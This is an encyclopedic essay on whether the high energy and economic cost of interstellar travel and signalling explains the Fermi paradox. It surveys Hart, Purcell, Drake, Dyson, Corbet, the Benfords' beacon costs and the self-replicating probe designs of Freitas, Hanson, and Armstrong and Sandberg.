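# The high cost of interstellar travel as an explanation of the Fermi paradox

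## The Fermi paradox and the explanation from cost

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that other civilizations exist and could have reached us, and the lack of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. The expectation comes mostly from the number of stars in our galaxy, the Milky Way, which has a few hundred billion. The usual reasoning is that even if intelligent life is unlikely to arise at any one site, so many sites should still produce plenty of civilizations that we could observe. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) sets out this reasoning and then disputes it.

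The cost explanation, one of the oldest proposed solutions to the Fermi paradox, is that other civilizations exist but stay near home because interstellar travel costs more than any of them would pay. A fuller version extends this to powerful signalling, particularly to beacons, which are transmitters built to attract the attention of unknown civilizations across interstellar distances.

The galaxy's age makes the silence harder to explain than the number of stars alone would. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c) could cross the galaxy in about a million years, and the galaxy is about ten billion years old. Settlers who paused at each new star would need longer, but still far less than ten billion years. In *Fermi's Paradox*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2009) puts the time to settle the galaxy at between one million and 100 million years. He also cites calculations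 by Charles Lineweaver and colleagues that the median Earth-like planet is about 1.9 billion years older than Earth. If civilizations arise on such planets at roughly the pace ours did, a typical one has had a head start nearly twenty times as long as the slowest settlement would take.

### Hart's argument from absence

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, the astronomer Michael Hart (1975) built a formal argument on what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. He reasoned that if such beings lived elsewhere in the galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and settled the galaxy, as people settled the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist.

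Hart recognized that Fact A might have some other cause, and he sorted the rival explanations into four classes. In physical explanations, space travel is infeasible. In sociological explanations, extraterrestrials choose not to come, whether from lack of interest, politics or self-destruction. In temporal explanations, they set out too recently to have arrived. In the last class, they did visit Earth, but we do not observe them here now.

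Hart rejected all four classes of explanation. He answered the temporal class, which holds that nobody has had time to reach us, by estimating how fast colonization would spread. Ships moving at 0.1c from colony to colony would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if each stop lasted as long as a voyage. For nobody to have reached us yet, the first spacefaring species would have had to appear within the last two million years of the galaxy's ten-billion-year history, with humans following soon after. Hart thought that was too remarkable a coincidence.

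The speed at which settlement would spread is the most uncertain number in the argument. Carl Sagan compared it to the growth of Rome, which took centuries to build although a person can walk across it in an afternoon. In *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens ... Where Is Everybody?*, the physicist Stephen Webb (2015) reviews the models that followed Hart's. Eric Jones assumed that population growth drives settlement and calculated that settling the galaxy would take five million years, though he later preferred a figure of 60 million. William Newman and Sagan assumed zero population growth and got 13 billion years, which would explain the absence of visitors without any appeal to cost. Their critics replied that the assumed growth was too low, and that the galaxy's rotation speeds the spread of settlement by stretching the settled region into a spiral. Most of the settlement models that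 Webb reports give times far shorter than the age of the galaxy.

Cost straddles two of Hart's classes. The explanation is physical if the cost of travel is prohibitive for every civilization, and sociological if travel is possible but not worth the cost. Hart objected that a sociological explanation must hold for every civilization at all times, because a single exception would be enough to fill the galaxy. If the inhabitants of a planet of Vega preferred contemplation to travel in 600,000 BC, they must still have preferred it in 599,000 BC and in every later millennium, and so must the inhabitants of Procyon, Sirius and Altair. Cost meets this requirement better than a cultural preference does, because every civilization faces the same physics, but civilizations facing the same cost may still decide differently.

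### Fermi's doubt and Webb's surveys

The paradox is named after Fermi rather than Hart, but Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, argues that it shouldn't carry Fermi's name. Fermi published nothing on the subject. The surviving evidence is a set of letters that Eric Jones solicited in 1984 from the three other people at the lunch, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. York recalled Fermi concluding that we might have had no visitors because interstellar flight is impossible, or is possible but "always judged to be not worth the effort", or because technological civilizations don't last long enough. Teller remembered little beyond a remark about great distances and our part of the galaxy being remote. Gray points out that none of the three recalled Fermi doubting that extraterrestrials exist. The phrase "Fermi's paradox" first appeared in print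 in 1977, in a paper by David Stephenson that cited Hart.

The cost explanation seems to be as old as the question. The evidence is thin, because it comes from letters written 34 years after the lunch, and only York's puts the point in terms of cost. York also remembered Fermi estimating the chances of life and technology and concluding that visitors ought to have come long ago and many times over, which sounds much like the paradox as people now understand it. Ćirković replied to Gray in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016) that nobody knows for certain what Fermi said, and that it matters little. In his view, the real puzzle is the lack of any trace of other civilizations, near or far, and infeasible travel is one special case among the solutions.

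The first edition of Webb's book, from 2002, collected 50 solutions to the Fermi paradox, and the second, from 2015, collected 75. Neither edition has an entry with "cost" in its title. The closest is "The Stars Are Far Away", which in both editions opens the chapter on civilizations that exist but that we have not noticed. Other entries in the 2015 edition also mention cost, for instance as a reason a civilization might prefer virtual worlds to real travel, or model itself on a city-state rather than an empire.

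Webb does not think distance can explain the paradox. Reputable scientists have proposed many methods of starflight, and other civilizations could be millions or billions of years older than ours, so he finds it hard to believe that none of them has the skill or the patience. He adds that distance might explain why nobody has visited but not why we have heard nothing. This second point is weaker than it looks, because when Gray wrote, radio searches had covered only a small part of the usable spectrum, and most had watched any one spot for only minutes. Webb himself concludes, in both editions, that nobody else is there. Such a conclusion implies that something makes it extremely unlikely that lifeless matter leads to a civilization that spreads visibly. The economist Robin Hanson named this obstacle in *The Great Filter*. The filter is "early" if it lies before our stage, as Webb's answer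 implies, and "late" if it lies after.

### The physics that sets the price

Whoever launches a starship has to supply its kinetic energy, which at speeds well below that of light equals half the ship's mass times the square of its speed. At 0.1c, or 30,000 kilometres a second, that comes to 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules for every kilogram, about 125 million kilowatt-hours. Halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter.

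A rocket pays more than this because it has to carry its fuel. It gains speed by throwing mass out behind it, and the fuel that it burns late in the voyage is cargo for the fuel that it burns early. Suppose the exhaust leaves at speed u relative to the ship. Throwing out a small mass dm raises the speed of a ship of mass m by u·dm/m. Adding up these steps gives the rocket equation:

mass ratio = e^(v/u)

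Here v is the speed gained, and the mass ratio is the rocket's mass with fuel divided by its mass after the fuel is spent. The ratio grows exponentially with v. A ship that stops at its destination must carry the fuel for slowing down while it accelerates, which squares the ratio.

The fuel needed therefore depends on the exhaust speed. Good chemical rockets manage about 4.5 kilometres a second. Reaching 0.1c with that exhaust would take a mass ratio nearly 2,900 digits long, so chemical fuel is out of the question. Hart answered the energy objection with nuclear fusion, using an energy balance rather than the rocket equation. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007 of the fuel's mass as energy, while the ship's kinetic energy at 0.1c is equivalent to 0.005 of its own mass. If a third of the fusion energy goes into the ship's motion, each tonne of ship needs 2.14 tonnes of fuel,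 a mass ratio of 3.14. Stopping at the destination squares the ratio to 9.88. The ship therefore sets out with about nine times its own mass in fuel, which Hart called "a rather modest requirement" because hydrogen is cheap and abundant.

The rocket equation gives the same 3.14 if the exhaust leaves at about 0.087c, which in turn requires slightly more than half of the fusion energy to go into the exhaust. That is a demanding specification for an engine nobody has built. With the exhaust held at that speed, the price of hurrying looks like this (Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is 4.2 light years away):

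| Cruising speed | Years to Proxima Centauri | Kinetic energy per kilogram | Mass ratio, including the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 422 | 4.5 × 10¹² joules | 1.3 |
| 0.05c | 84 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ joules | 3.1 |
| 0.1c | 42 | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules | 9.9 |
| 0.2c | 21 | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ joules | about 100 |
| 0.3c | 14 | 4 × 10¹⁵ joules | about 1,000 |

Each additional tenth of light speed multiplies the starting mass by ten, which is why the two camps can quote such different figures for the same trip. Hart complained that the physicist Edward Purcell had calculated enormous fuel loads because he considered only flight close to the speed of light.

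Distance hardly affects the energy a voyage needs. Space is so nearly empty that a ship coasts once its engine stops, so a voyage of forty light years takes ten times as long as one of four but almost no extra energy. The longer voyage does bring more wear, more collisions with dust and, if there is a crew, more years of keeping people alive. It needs much more energy only if the travellers want to shorten it by going faster. By Hart's reckoning, a frontier moving at 0.01c would still cross the galaxy in about 6.5 million years without pauses, or 13 million with them, at a hundredth of the kinetic energy per kilogram needed at 0.1c.

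Hart gave the fuel needed as a multiple of the ship's weight but never said how heavy the ship was. The solution he thought most direct was a ship on which generations live and die, which would have to be as large as a town, and its hydrogen fuel would weigh nine times as much as the ship. A lighter payload needs less fuel, which is why the argument against the cost explanation came to rely on machines. Frank Tipler brought self-replicating probes, also called von Neumann probes, into the debate in 1980. These uncrewed craft build copies of themselves from material at their destination and send the copies on. The replicator is the part that arrives and does the copying, not counting the rocket and fuel that stop it. By Hart's ratios, a craft carrying a one-tonne replicator would weigh about ten tonnes when it left home, if its engine and tanks weighed nothing.

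Not every design carries its fuel. The physicist Robert Forward proposed a thin sail pushed by a giant laser at home, and Webb says such a sail could reach 0.3c. A sail avoids the exponential growth in fuel with speed, but the laser still has to supply the kinetic energy, plus a good deal more that is lost as wasted light, and stopping at the destination is harder.

### What "too costly" can mean

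People who say that interstellar travel costs too much may mean any of three things, and evidence against one may not be evidence against the others.

The boldest form of the cost explanation is that physics and energy budgets put interstellar travel beyond any civilization's means. If true, it would meet Hart's demand for an explanation that applies to every civilization at all times. It is also the easiest form to refute, since a single method within some civilization's means would be enough. Its defenders have to account for civilizations with far more energy than ours, including those that possess a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. Compared with the energy such a swarm would collect, 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram is very little.

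A more cautious claim is that interstellar travel costs more than the alternatives at home. A civilization might be able to build a starship and still find that the same energy would provide more comfort or living space around its own star. The astronomer Frank Drake's energy comparison is an example of this argument. Another is a remark in a University of Maryland astronomy lecture that emigration cannot solve the Earth's problems because "the expense per person is utterly prohibitive". The lecturer allows that humans may still move out into the galaxy, given enough time. Both statements can be true, because starships may be hopeless as a way to house a population, but the calculation is different for a civilization that wants only to put one machine in orbit around another star.

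The remaining claim is that the return from travel does not justify the expense, whatever else the money might buy. York's recollection of Fermi comes closest to this one. Delay matters as much as energy here, because a future benefit is worth less than a present one. The discount rate is the percentage by which its value falls for each year of waiting. A probe sent to Proxima Centauri at 0.1c would deliver its first report after about 46 years, and at a discount rate of 3 per cent that report is worth about a quarter of what it would be worth today. At 0.01c the probe needs a hundredth of the kinetic energy, but the report takes about 430 years and its present value drops to a few millionths. A civilization that discounts the future at anything like human rates would therefore have little reason to send the slower probe, while one with a discount rate near zero would still launch it.

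## The case that travel and signalling cost too much

### Fast rockets and slower ones

The first calculations that made interstellar travel look hopeless concerned ships flying almost as fast as light. Purcell (1960), in *Radioastronomy and Communication Through Space*, imagined a crew that visits a star 12 light years away and is home again within 28 years, which requires a top speed of 0.99c. So close to the speed of light, relativity changes the rocket equation to

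mass ratio = ((c + v)/(c − v))^(c/2u)

with v the speed gained and u the exhaust speed, as before. A perfect fusion rocket would have an exhaust speed of about an eighth of c, and reaching 0.99c once would take a mass ratio of 1.6 billion. The crew also has to stop at the star, set off again and stop at home, and each of these burns multiplies the ratio by another 1.6 billion. The product is about 6 × 10³⁶, or roughly three billion Suns' worth of fuel for one ton of payload.

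Purcell therefore considered antimatter fuel, which turns entirely into energy when it meets ordinary matter and gives an exhaust speed of c. One burn would then need a mass ratio of only 14, but all four burns together would need about 40,000. A ten-ton payload would leave Earth on a 400,000-ton rocket, half of it antimatter, giving off about 10¹⁸ watts of gamma rays. That is several times the power of the sunlight reaching Earth, and Purcell said the problem would be to shield the Earth rather than the crew. He concluded that such travel belonged "on the cereal box".

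The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner was just as negative in 1962, but his main worry was the weight of the engine. According to his later summary in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (von Hoerner 1975), fission could take a ship to a tenth of light speed at most, and fusion to less than a fifth. To accelerate in a reasonable time, the engine would have to produce 3 megawatts for every gram of rocket. At that ratio, a power station big enough for a small city could weigh no more than 50 paper clips. He had thought nobody would ever build such an engine, but in 1975 he wrote that "this was wrong."

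The physicist Freeman Dyson had changed his mind about interstellar travel because of a ship design that used exploding hydrogen bombs for propulsion and giant shock absorbers to cushion the blasts. *Interstellar Transport*, his 1968 paper, described two versions. The cautious one weighs ten million tons empty, carries 30 million tons of bombs and can change its speed by a total of 1,000 kilometres a second. It could carry a town of 20,000 people, and its fuel would cost about one year's American national product. The optimistic version is much smaller, can change its speed by 10,000 kilometres a second and costs a tenth as much. Dyson granted that Purcell had ruled out round trips of ten years or so, but Purcell's calculation does not apply to voyages lasting centuries.

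The mass ratios from this literature show how much of the difficulty comes from speed:

| Source | Voyage | Top speed | Mass ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purcell | Round trip, antimatter | 0.99c | about 40,000 |
| Sagan | One way with a stop, all fuel turned to energy | 0.999c | about 2,000 |
| Wolfe (1985), in *On the Question of Interstellar Travel* | Round trip, antimatter | 0.7c | 34 |
| Wolfe | Round trip, antimatter | 0.2c | about 2 |
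| Dyson | Hydrogen bombs, cautious design | 0.003c, or half that with a stop | 4 |

In 1963, Sagan hoped that a ramjet, a ship that scoops up interstellar hydrogen as it flies, could reach high speeds without carrying its fuel. For a payload of 1,000 tonnes in ordinary interstellar space, the scoop would need a radius of about 2,000 kilometres.

Even a slower ship might need heavy shielding against dust. Wolfe, a NASA scientist, considered what would happen if interstellar space had the same mix of particle sizes as the space between our planets, even at a tenth of the density. A large ship on a ten-light-year round trip would then be expected to hit something weighing 100 grams. At 0.2c, the impact would release as much energy as a 40-kiloton bomb. Wolfe calculated that the ship would need a shield equivalent to ten metres of solid tungsten, weighing two million tons, or 200 times as much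 as the ship itself. This result depends mostly on the assumed particle sizes, and Drake, in the same 1985 conference volume, noted that studies of meteors had found no sign of such large interstellar particles in the inner solar system.

Dyson expected economic growth to make starships affordable. If the American economy kept growing by 4 per cent a year, it would be a thousand times larger in about 200 years, and a $100 billion starship would then seem as affordable as a Saturn V Moon rocket did in 1968. But von Hoerner estimated that producing more than about 300 times as much energy as in 1972 would overheat the planet, whatever the source, so energy use on Earth could not also rise a thousandfold. The economy would have to grow without using proportionally more energy, or move much of its industry into space.

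### Drake's comparison

Drake (1985) argued that even a slower ship would not be worth the energy it needed. He assumed a voyage of ten light years in 100 years, about the longest that creatures with human lifespans might tolerate. Reaching the required speed of 0.1c takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram. He compared this with building orbiting colonies in the home system, as the physicist Gerard O'Neill had proposed. Lifting a kilogram from Earth's surface to an orbit as distant as the Moon's takes about 6 × 10⁷ joules, nearly all of it to overcome Earth's gravity. Sending a kilogram to the stars therefore takes about seven million times as much energy as sending it to a colony at home.

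Drake thought the ratio was closer to 100 million. Most of the increase comes from braking, because a ship at 0.1c must slow down with its engine rather than with air resistance or a close pass by a planet or star. He estimated that braking multiplies the energy by ten. Hart's fusion figures put the increase in fuel at only about fourfold, but the difference hardly matters when the ratio is in the millions. Longer voyages also need more life support and protection for each colonist, and very fast engines may waste more energy. Home colonies get cheaper after the first, because builders can take material from asteroids instead of lifting it from a planet.

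Drake estimated that a minimal mission would need 8 × 10²¹ joules, about 100 times the energy the United States produced in a year from all sources. A mission that brakes on arrival would need more than 8 × 10²² joules, or a thousand years' worth. The smaller figure matches a ship Drake had described in a popular magazine article, *In Which Klingons Became Chimeras* (1981), with 100 colonists and ten tons of ship for each of them. That ship's kinetic energy is only about 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules, so most of the estimate is an allowance for losses in making and using the fuel. Drake thought cheaper energy would not make such a mission affordable, because storing and transporting so much of it would always be expensive.

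Drake knew that people do extravagant things, such as building pyramids and climbing Everest. His counterexample was Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which its makers built in small numbers and gave up when they saw its poor returns. Nobody has built a mile-high tower either, and high costs ended the Apollo Moon landings early. He expected other civilizations to behave similarly: a few might launch a colony and then stop because of the cost, and some might send scientific missions. We would know nothing about these voyages, he added, "even if very many of them had occurred." Drake's argument therefore allows for some interstellar travel, but it requires every civilization to stop long before it has filled the galaxy.

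Concorde failed partly because ordinary jets took passengers to the same cities for less money. Colonies in the home system are a similar substitute for interstellar ones if the aim is living space, but a poor one if the aim is to see another star close up or to gain the two things Dyson thought colonists would want: survival of a catastrophe that engulfs the whole home system, and freedom from the home government. Wolfe disputed the need to leave in order to survive. He argued that when the Sun swells into a red giant, the solar system's inhabitants could move their habitats out beyond Jupiter, then move them back in and live for tens of billions of years around the white dwarf that remains. This would protect them from the death of a star like the Sun, but not from a war among the habitats, and it would not help people who want to get away from their neighbours.

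### Whether a rich civilization would notice the bill

Lawrence Boyle, a reader in Chicago, objected in a letter to Cosmic Search (*Letters*, 1981) that whether a mission is possible depends on its share of the civilization's total energy, and that the absolute amount matters little. He pointed out that the entire energy budget of the United States in 1900 was smaller than that of a Saturn V's first stage, yet Americans reached the Moon 69 years later. The example is sloppy, because a rocket stage burns for only a few minutes and can rival a country in power but not in the energy used over a year. His principle doesn't depend on the example, however, and Freitas (1979) had already applied it in *Xenology* to Purcell's 10¹⁸-watt ship. The ship would take 1 per cent of the power of a civilization commanding 10²⁰ watts, and about a hundred-millionth of the power of one that used the entire output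 of its star.

Drake replied that Boyle was right up to a certain level of wealth, but that beyond it the absolute cost matters more because there are always more appealing things to buy. He compared a rich civilization to a family that can afford to travel anywhere. They may visit the Antarctic once to see what it is like, but after that they go to Tahiti and Paris. Drake also admitted that nobody can predict "galactic sociology" and that only searching would settle the matter.

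This reply is hard to sustain as an argument about cost because so much energy is available. Drake estimated that a mission that brakes would need 8 × 10²² joules, which is about five days of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. The Sun puts out that much in 0.2 milliseconds. A civilization with a Dyson swarm could launch about 160,000 such missions a year with a millionth of the Sun's output.

Drake's alternative to interstellar travel, building colonies around the Sun, further weakens the argument that starships take too much energy. He calculated that sunlight could support about 10²² people in such colonies. Divided among them, the energy for a starship that can brake at its destination is eight joules per person, roughly what it takes to lift a bag of sugar onto a table. Each person's share would shrink as the colonies grew. If their inhabitants stayed home, they would do so by preference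 rather than because of the energy required. Drake's explanation then becomes one of those Hart classed as sociological, which must hold for every civilization at all times. It may be true of most civilizations, but the energy figures give little reason to think it true of all, though they remain a strong argument against shipping surplus population to the stars.

### Crowded home systems should glow

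Drake set out to solve the problem of surplus population, and here the arithmetic supports his case. Von Hoerner showed that emigration cannot keep up with steady growth, even for a civilization with perfect technology. If its population grows by 2 per cent a year and it settles every habitable planet it reaches, after 500 years its territory would be 150 light years in radius and its frontier would have to move faster than light to keep up. But colonies at home would fill up too, since at that rate today's human population would reach Drake's 10²² in about 1,400 years.

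A system that full would be conspicuous. Its inhabitants would use all of their star's light, about 40 kilowatts each, and that energy would end up as heat, which the colonies would have to radiate away to avoid overheating. Von Hoerner, following a suggestion of Dyson's, noted that collectors a little farther from the Sun than the Earth is would be at about 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, and would shine most brightly in the infrared, at a wavelength near 10 microns. A distant astronomer would see a star that was faint in visible light and much brighter than normal in the infrared.

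Astronomers have looked for Dyson swarms for more than fifty years. Von Hoerner (1973) reported in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication* that they had found infrared stars and explained them by natural causes. Corbet (2025) reviews the recent work in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*. In 2024 Gabriella Contardo and David Hogg listed 54 stars with unexplained extra infrared light, and a similar search by Matías Suazo and colleagues produced seven candidates. Andrew Blain questioned the candidates the same year and doubted that such structures would be easy to detect. The star KIC 8462852 dims deeply and irregularly, which some astronomers attributed to a partly built swarm. But the dimming has several possible natural causes, and radio and optical searches found no signals from the star. Nobody had confirmed a Dyson swarm when Corbet's review appeared in December 2025.

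If civilizations keep growing and house everyone in their home systems, as Drake thought rational, some should by now have filled those systems and begun to glow in the infrared. Drake's explanation can avoid this problem by supposing that they stop growing early. A system with 10¹⁵ inhabitants using 40 kilowatts each would use only a ten-millionth of a Sun-like star's output, which no infrared survey would detect. Wolfe expected something similar, because a species that never balances its population with its planet would probably not last long enough to reach the stars. But a civilization that has stopped growing doesn't need new living space, so the ratio of 100 million between providing it at another star and providing it at home no longer explains why the civilization stays home.

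### Corbet's mundane galaxy

Corbet, an astronomer at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, explains the missing heat with a principle of "radical mundanity", which holds that the least exotic explanation consistent with physics is the most likely. From this he infers that the galaxy contains a modest number of civilizations and that all of them face the same limit on technology, somewhat above our level and far below a Dyson swarm. Since physics sets the limit, it applies to every species whatever its biology or politics. On this view, there are no swarms because no civilization can build one or because none needs that much power.

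The evidence for a technological ceiling is thin. Corbet cites the slowing of Moore's law in computer chips, the fall in American energy use per person since 1979, and a study that found scientific papers and patents becoming less disruptive. These trends cover only a few decades on one planet, and the fall in energy use may show only that Americans have become more efficient.

The technological ceiling does not rule out interstellar travel either. Corbet accepts that technology close to ours could reach the nearest stars, citing a fusion rocket design with a theoretical speed of 0.12c, and allows that launching a few self-replicating probes might not cost much when spread over a civilization's lifetime. In Corbet's account, civilizations stop exploring out of boredom and fear. As their probes keep finding others at the same technological plateau, they learn less from each discovery, but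 the probes could still malfunction and turn on someone. Eventually, another encounter isn't worth the risk. This explanation depends mainly on the poor return from exploration and very little on the energy required.

Corbet uses a toy model to estimate how far exploration would get. In it, 100,000 civilizations are spread evenly through a disc the size of the Milky Way, and each loses interest after meeting 100 others, a number Corbet calls arbitrary. Each civilization therefore explores about 0.1 per cent of the galaxy before stopping. If its probes advance at an average of 0.001c, including the time they take to copy themselves, they reach about 1,800 light years in 1.85 million years. With only 10,000 civilizations, they reach nearly 6,000 light years in 5.7 million years.

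The model limits how much of the galaxy each civilization explores, but it does much less to keep visitors away from any particular place. If 100,000 civilizations each cover a thousandth of the galaxy, a typical star lies within range of about 100 of them. For Earth to lie outside every range, fewer than about one civilization in a hundred could have sent out probes. Corbet expects the explored regions to overlap, so that later civilizations often join a network of contacts instead of starting their own search, but about a thousand regions are still enough to cover the whole galaxy. The model can explain why no single species has taken over the Milky Way, but it doesn't explain why there is no sign of a probe here, unless the probes left nothing behind or we haven't looked properly. Searches of the Moon and Mars for artefacts have hardly begun. Corbet also suggests that civilizations may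 never send probes because they pick up each other's stray radio signals first.

Corbet says the weakest part of the argument is its assumption that there are enough civilizations to make exploration dull, or else that none of them wants self-replicating probes. In an emptier galaxy every discovery would be precious, and Corbet says a solitary civilization would have a strong motive to keep searching. Boredom can therefore explain the paradox only in a crowded galaxy, where more civilizations would have to lose interest, without exception.

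### What a signal costs

Radio takes far less energy than travel, which was the point of Purcell's lecture. He calculated that a ten-word telegram could cross 12 light years for a dollar's worth of electricity, given a reasonably large antenna at each end. A one-megawatt transmitter with a 300-foot dish, transmitting in a very narrow frequency band, would be detectable by a similar dish several hundred light years away. The energy of Drake's braking starship would run that transmitter for 2.5 billion years.

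Both of these assume that the sender knows where to point. A beacon meant for strangers has to reach many stars, and the energy it needs depends heavily on how it does so. A 300-foot dish at Purcell's wavelength of 21 centimetres concentrates its power about a million times, so a beacon equally strong in every direction would need a million megawatts. It would use as much energy as Drake's ship in about 2,500 years. This may be why some writers deny that signals have any advantage. Freitas (1980), in *Interstellar Probes*, held that advanced societies would find probes and signals "energetically indistinguishable", and AstroSearch's *Debunking the Myths of Interstellar Probes* lists the claim that probes are more expensive as its first myth. Their argument is reasonable for a beacon that transmits in every direction for thousands of years, but a sender trying to save energy would not build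 one.

In *Messaging with Cost-Optimized Interstellar Beacons* (2010), James, Gregory and Dominic Benford calculated the cheapest way to build a beacon with a given range. At a given wavelength, the strength of the signal at the receiver depends on the transmitter's power multiplied by the antenna's area, because a larger antenna makes a narrower beam. If the price of each rises in proportion to its size, a given signal strength fixes the product of the two amounts spent, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. For example, spending 10 on each costs 20, while spending 5 on one and 20 on the other gives the same signal for 25. Doubling the range requires four times the product, which the sender gets by doubling both amounts, so the total price rises only in proportion to distance. The Benfords estimated that a beacon with galactic reach would cost a few billion dollars with present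 technology.

A cheap beacon sweeps a narrow beam from star to star, so each star receives a short burst followed by a long silence. The brief radio searches that Gray described would probably miss such a signal.

If signalling costs this much less than travel, civilizations that stay home because of the cost should still be sending signals. Wolfe believed that they were, and that the main reason not to travel was that information could be exchanged at the speed of light. Drake likewise ended his paper with the hope that radio searches would find them. Drake's version of the cost explanation therefore predicts that we will eventually detect a signal, and it cannot explain continued silence after thorough searches.

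Two arguments might supply the extra reason. Purcell advised listening for a long time before transmitting, because receiving is easier and any civilization we hear is likely to be ahead of us. If everybody follows that advice, nobody transmits. Corbet doubts that anyone would run a powerful beacon for the millions of years listeners might take to evolve, since the power would always have other uses, except perhaps at a remote site where nobody else wanted it. Then the only signals to find would be accidental leakage. Corbet notes that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might detect leakage like Earth's from about 650 light years away. In the toy model with 100,000 civilizations, about ten should be within that distance.

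## The case that self-replicating probes make expansion cheap

Drake estimated the cost of a ship that the home civilization equips in full, and it would have to buy another for the next star. With self-replicating probes, the civilization pays only for the first probe or the first few, because the probes build the rest from local material and energy. If the number of probes doubles every generation, they outnumber the galaxy's 250 billion stars after 38 generations.

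Frank Tipler's 1980 paper, *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist*, argued that any species capable of starflight would develop self-replicating probes, because they are the cheapest way to explore. We see none in the solar system, so he concluded that no such species exists. The biologist Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, observed that Tipler had replaced Hart's living colonists with machines to avoid the cost of keeping colonists alive. According to Universe Today's *Why would an alien civilization send out Von Neumann probes?*, Tipler estimated that exploring the galaxy would take about 300 million years. That is an average advance of only 0.0003c, so his argument doesn't depend on fast ships. The survey chapter *More Recent Developments* quotes his claim that a von Neumann machine "cannot become obsolete", even on a long voyage, because its owners can radio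 it instructions for building the latest devices.

The engineer Alex Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, makes the same case by treating the first probe as a capital cost spread over all its descendants, which are "economically free to the sending civilization". The saving depends on how many stars the sender wants to visit. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, found that replicating probes are better than one-shot probes for searches of more than about 1,000 stars, out to more than 100 light years.

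### Freitas's factory

Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, estimated the weight of such a machine. He started from Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for an uncrewed fusion craft that would fly past Barnard's star, and enlarged it so that it could stop there. His probe weighs 10.7 million tons with fuel, about 200 times as much as Daedalus, and cruises at 0.12c. Its 1,000-ton payload includes a 443-ton "seed" that lands on a small moon of a giant planet.

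The seed spends 500 years growing into a factory of 346,000 tons, in which robots dig ore, refine it and make parts while balloon-borne plants extract fusion fuel from the planet's atmosphere. The factory then takes another 500 years to build and fuel one new probe. The first copy therefore takes about a thousand years, though later writers often quote the replication time as 500. Growing the factory first is still much faster than building the probe with only the machines the seed brought, which would take 390,000 years. If the seed grew for a thousand years instead of 500, the factory could build three probes every two years.

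The first voyage would still take a lot of material and energy. The payload weighs as much as Drake's whole colony ship, and the ten million tons of deuterium and helium-3 would release about 3.5 × 10²⁴ joules if all of it fused, some 40 times what Drake allowed for a ship that brakes. To get around this, Freitas proposed testing the seed in our own solar system, where it would build the first starship from local material. The sender would then only have to supply one seed and wait about a thousand years.

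### Hanson's frontier

Hanson expected much lighter machines. In *The Great Filter* he suggested that fast, self-reproducing, intelligent probes weighing less than a kilogram might be possible within a few centuries. He also thought that competition would push colonists to use them. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a wave of colonists who land at "oases" such as stars, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards new ones. Suppose a colony has gathered resources R, a launch facility costs F, each seed costs C, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the trip. The colony can then expect at least one successful offspring if

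R ≥ F + C × A

High costs slow the wave down because colonies must save for longer or send slower seeds. They stop it only if no combination of speed, distance, sturdiness and waiting time satisfies the inequality, which is what proponents of the cost explanation have to prove.

Among colonists who can meet this condition, those who advance fastest come to dominate the frontier. Hanson found that they would favor speed so heavily that, on average, only one seed from each oasis would survive to found a colony. Sturdier seeds would therefore be very valuable. If a plain seed has one chance in a trillion of arriving, a seed that penetrates twice as far has one in a million, and doubling that distance again gives one in a thousand.

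The model requires colonists who vary in their aims and are free to act on them. It also weakens Tipler's inference from absence, because few colonists stay behind the frontier. A region they passed through long ago might be quiet and full of unused resources, with occasional untouched systems like ours. Hanson also conceded in *The Great Filter* that space between the stars may be harsher than we realize, which could make fast travel effectively impossible even for tiny machines.

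### Six hours of sunlight

The most ambitious cost estimate comes from two Oxford researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated what it would take to send replicators to every galaxy that a probe from here can still reach. (The expansion of the universe has put the rest out of range.)

"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes a replicator that weighs 30 grams, including its computer and manipulator arms. The estimate draws on examples from nature. The smallest acorn weighs about a gram and builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns, and a bacterium weighing less than a trillionth of a gram can copy itself. DNA could store all the data the replicator needs in a few grams. The paper's upper limit is 500 tons, based on Freitas's seed.

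Fixed launchers in the home system accelerate the probe with coilguns, which use magnetic fields, or with lasers and particle beams, so the probe carries fuel only for stopping. "Eternity in Six Hours" assumes an exhaust speed of 0.0843c for a fusion rocket. The relativistic rocket equation then gives a mass ratio of about 670 for braking from 0.5c, so a probe carrying the 30-gram replicator has a launch mass of 20 kilograms. Braking from 0.8c requires a mass ratio of about 450,000 and a launch mass of 13.6 tons, which the paper rounds up to 15.

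In Armstrong and Sandberg's proposal, a Dyson swarm built from Mercury powers the launchers. They began with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface, which would supply about three gigawatts. They assumed that a tenth of the energy lifts material into space, that half the material is usable, and that turning it into collectors takes five years. On those figures, each square kilometre of collector powers the mining for more than 600 others in five years. Six such rounds are enough to surround the Sun, and Mercury is gone after 31 years, most of it in the last four.

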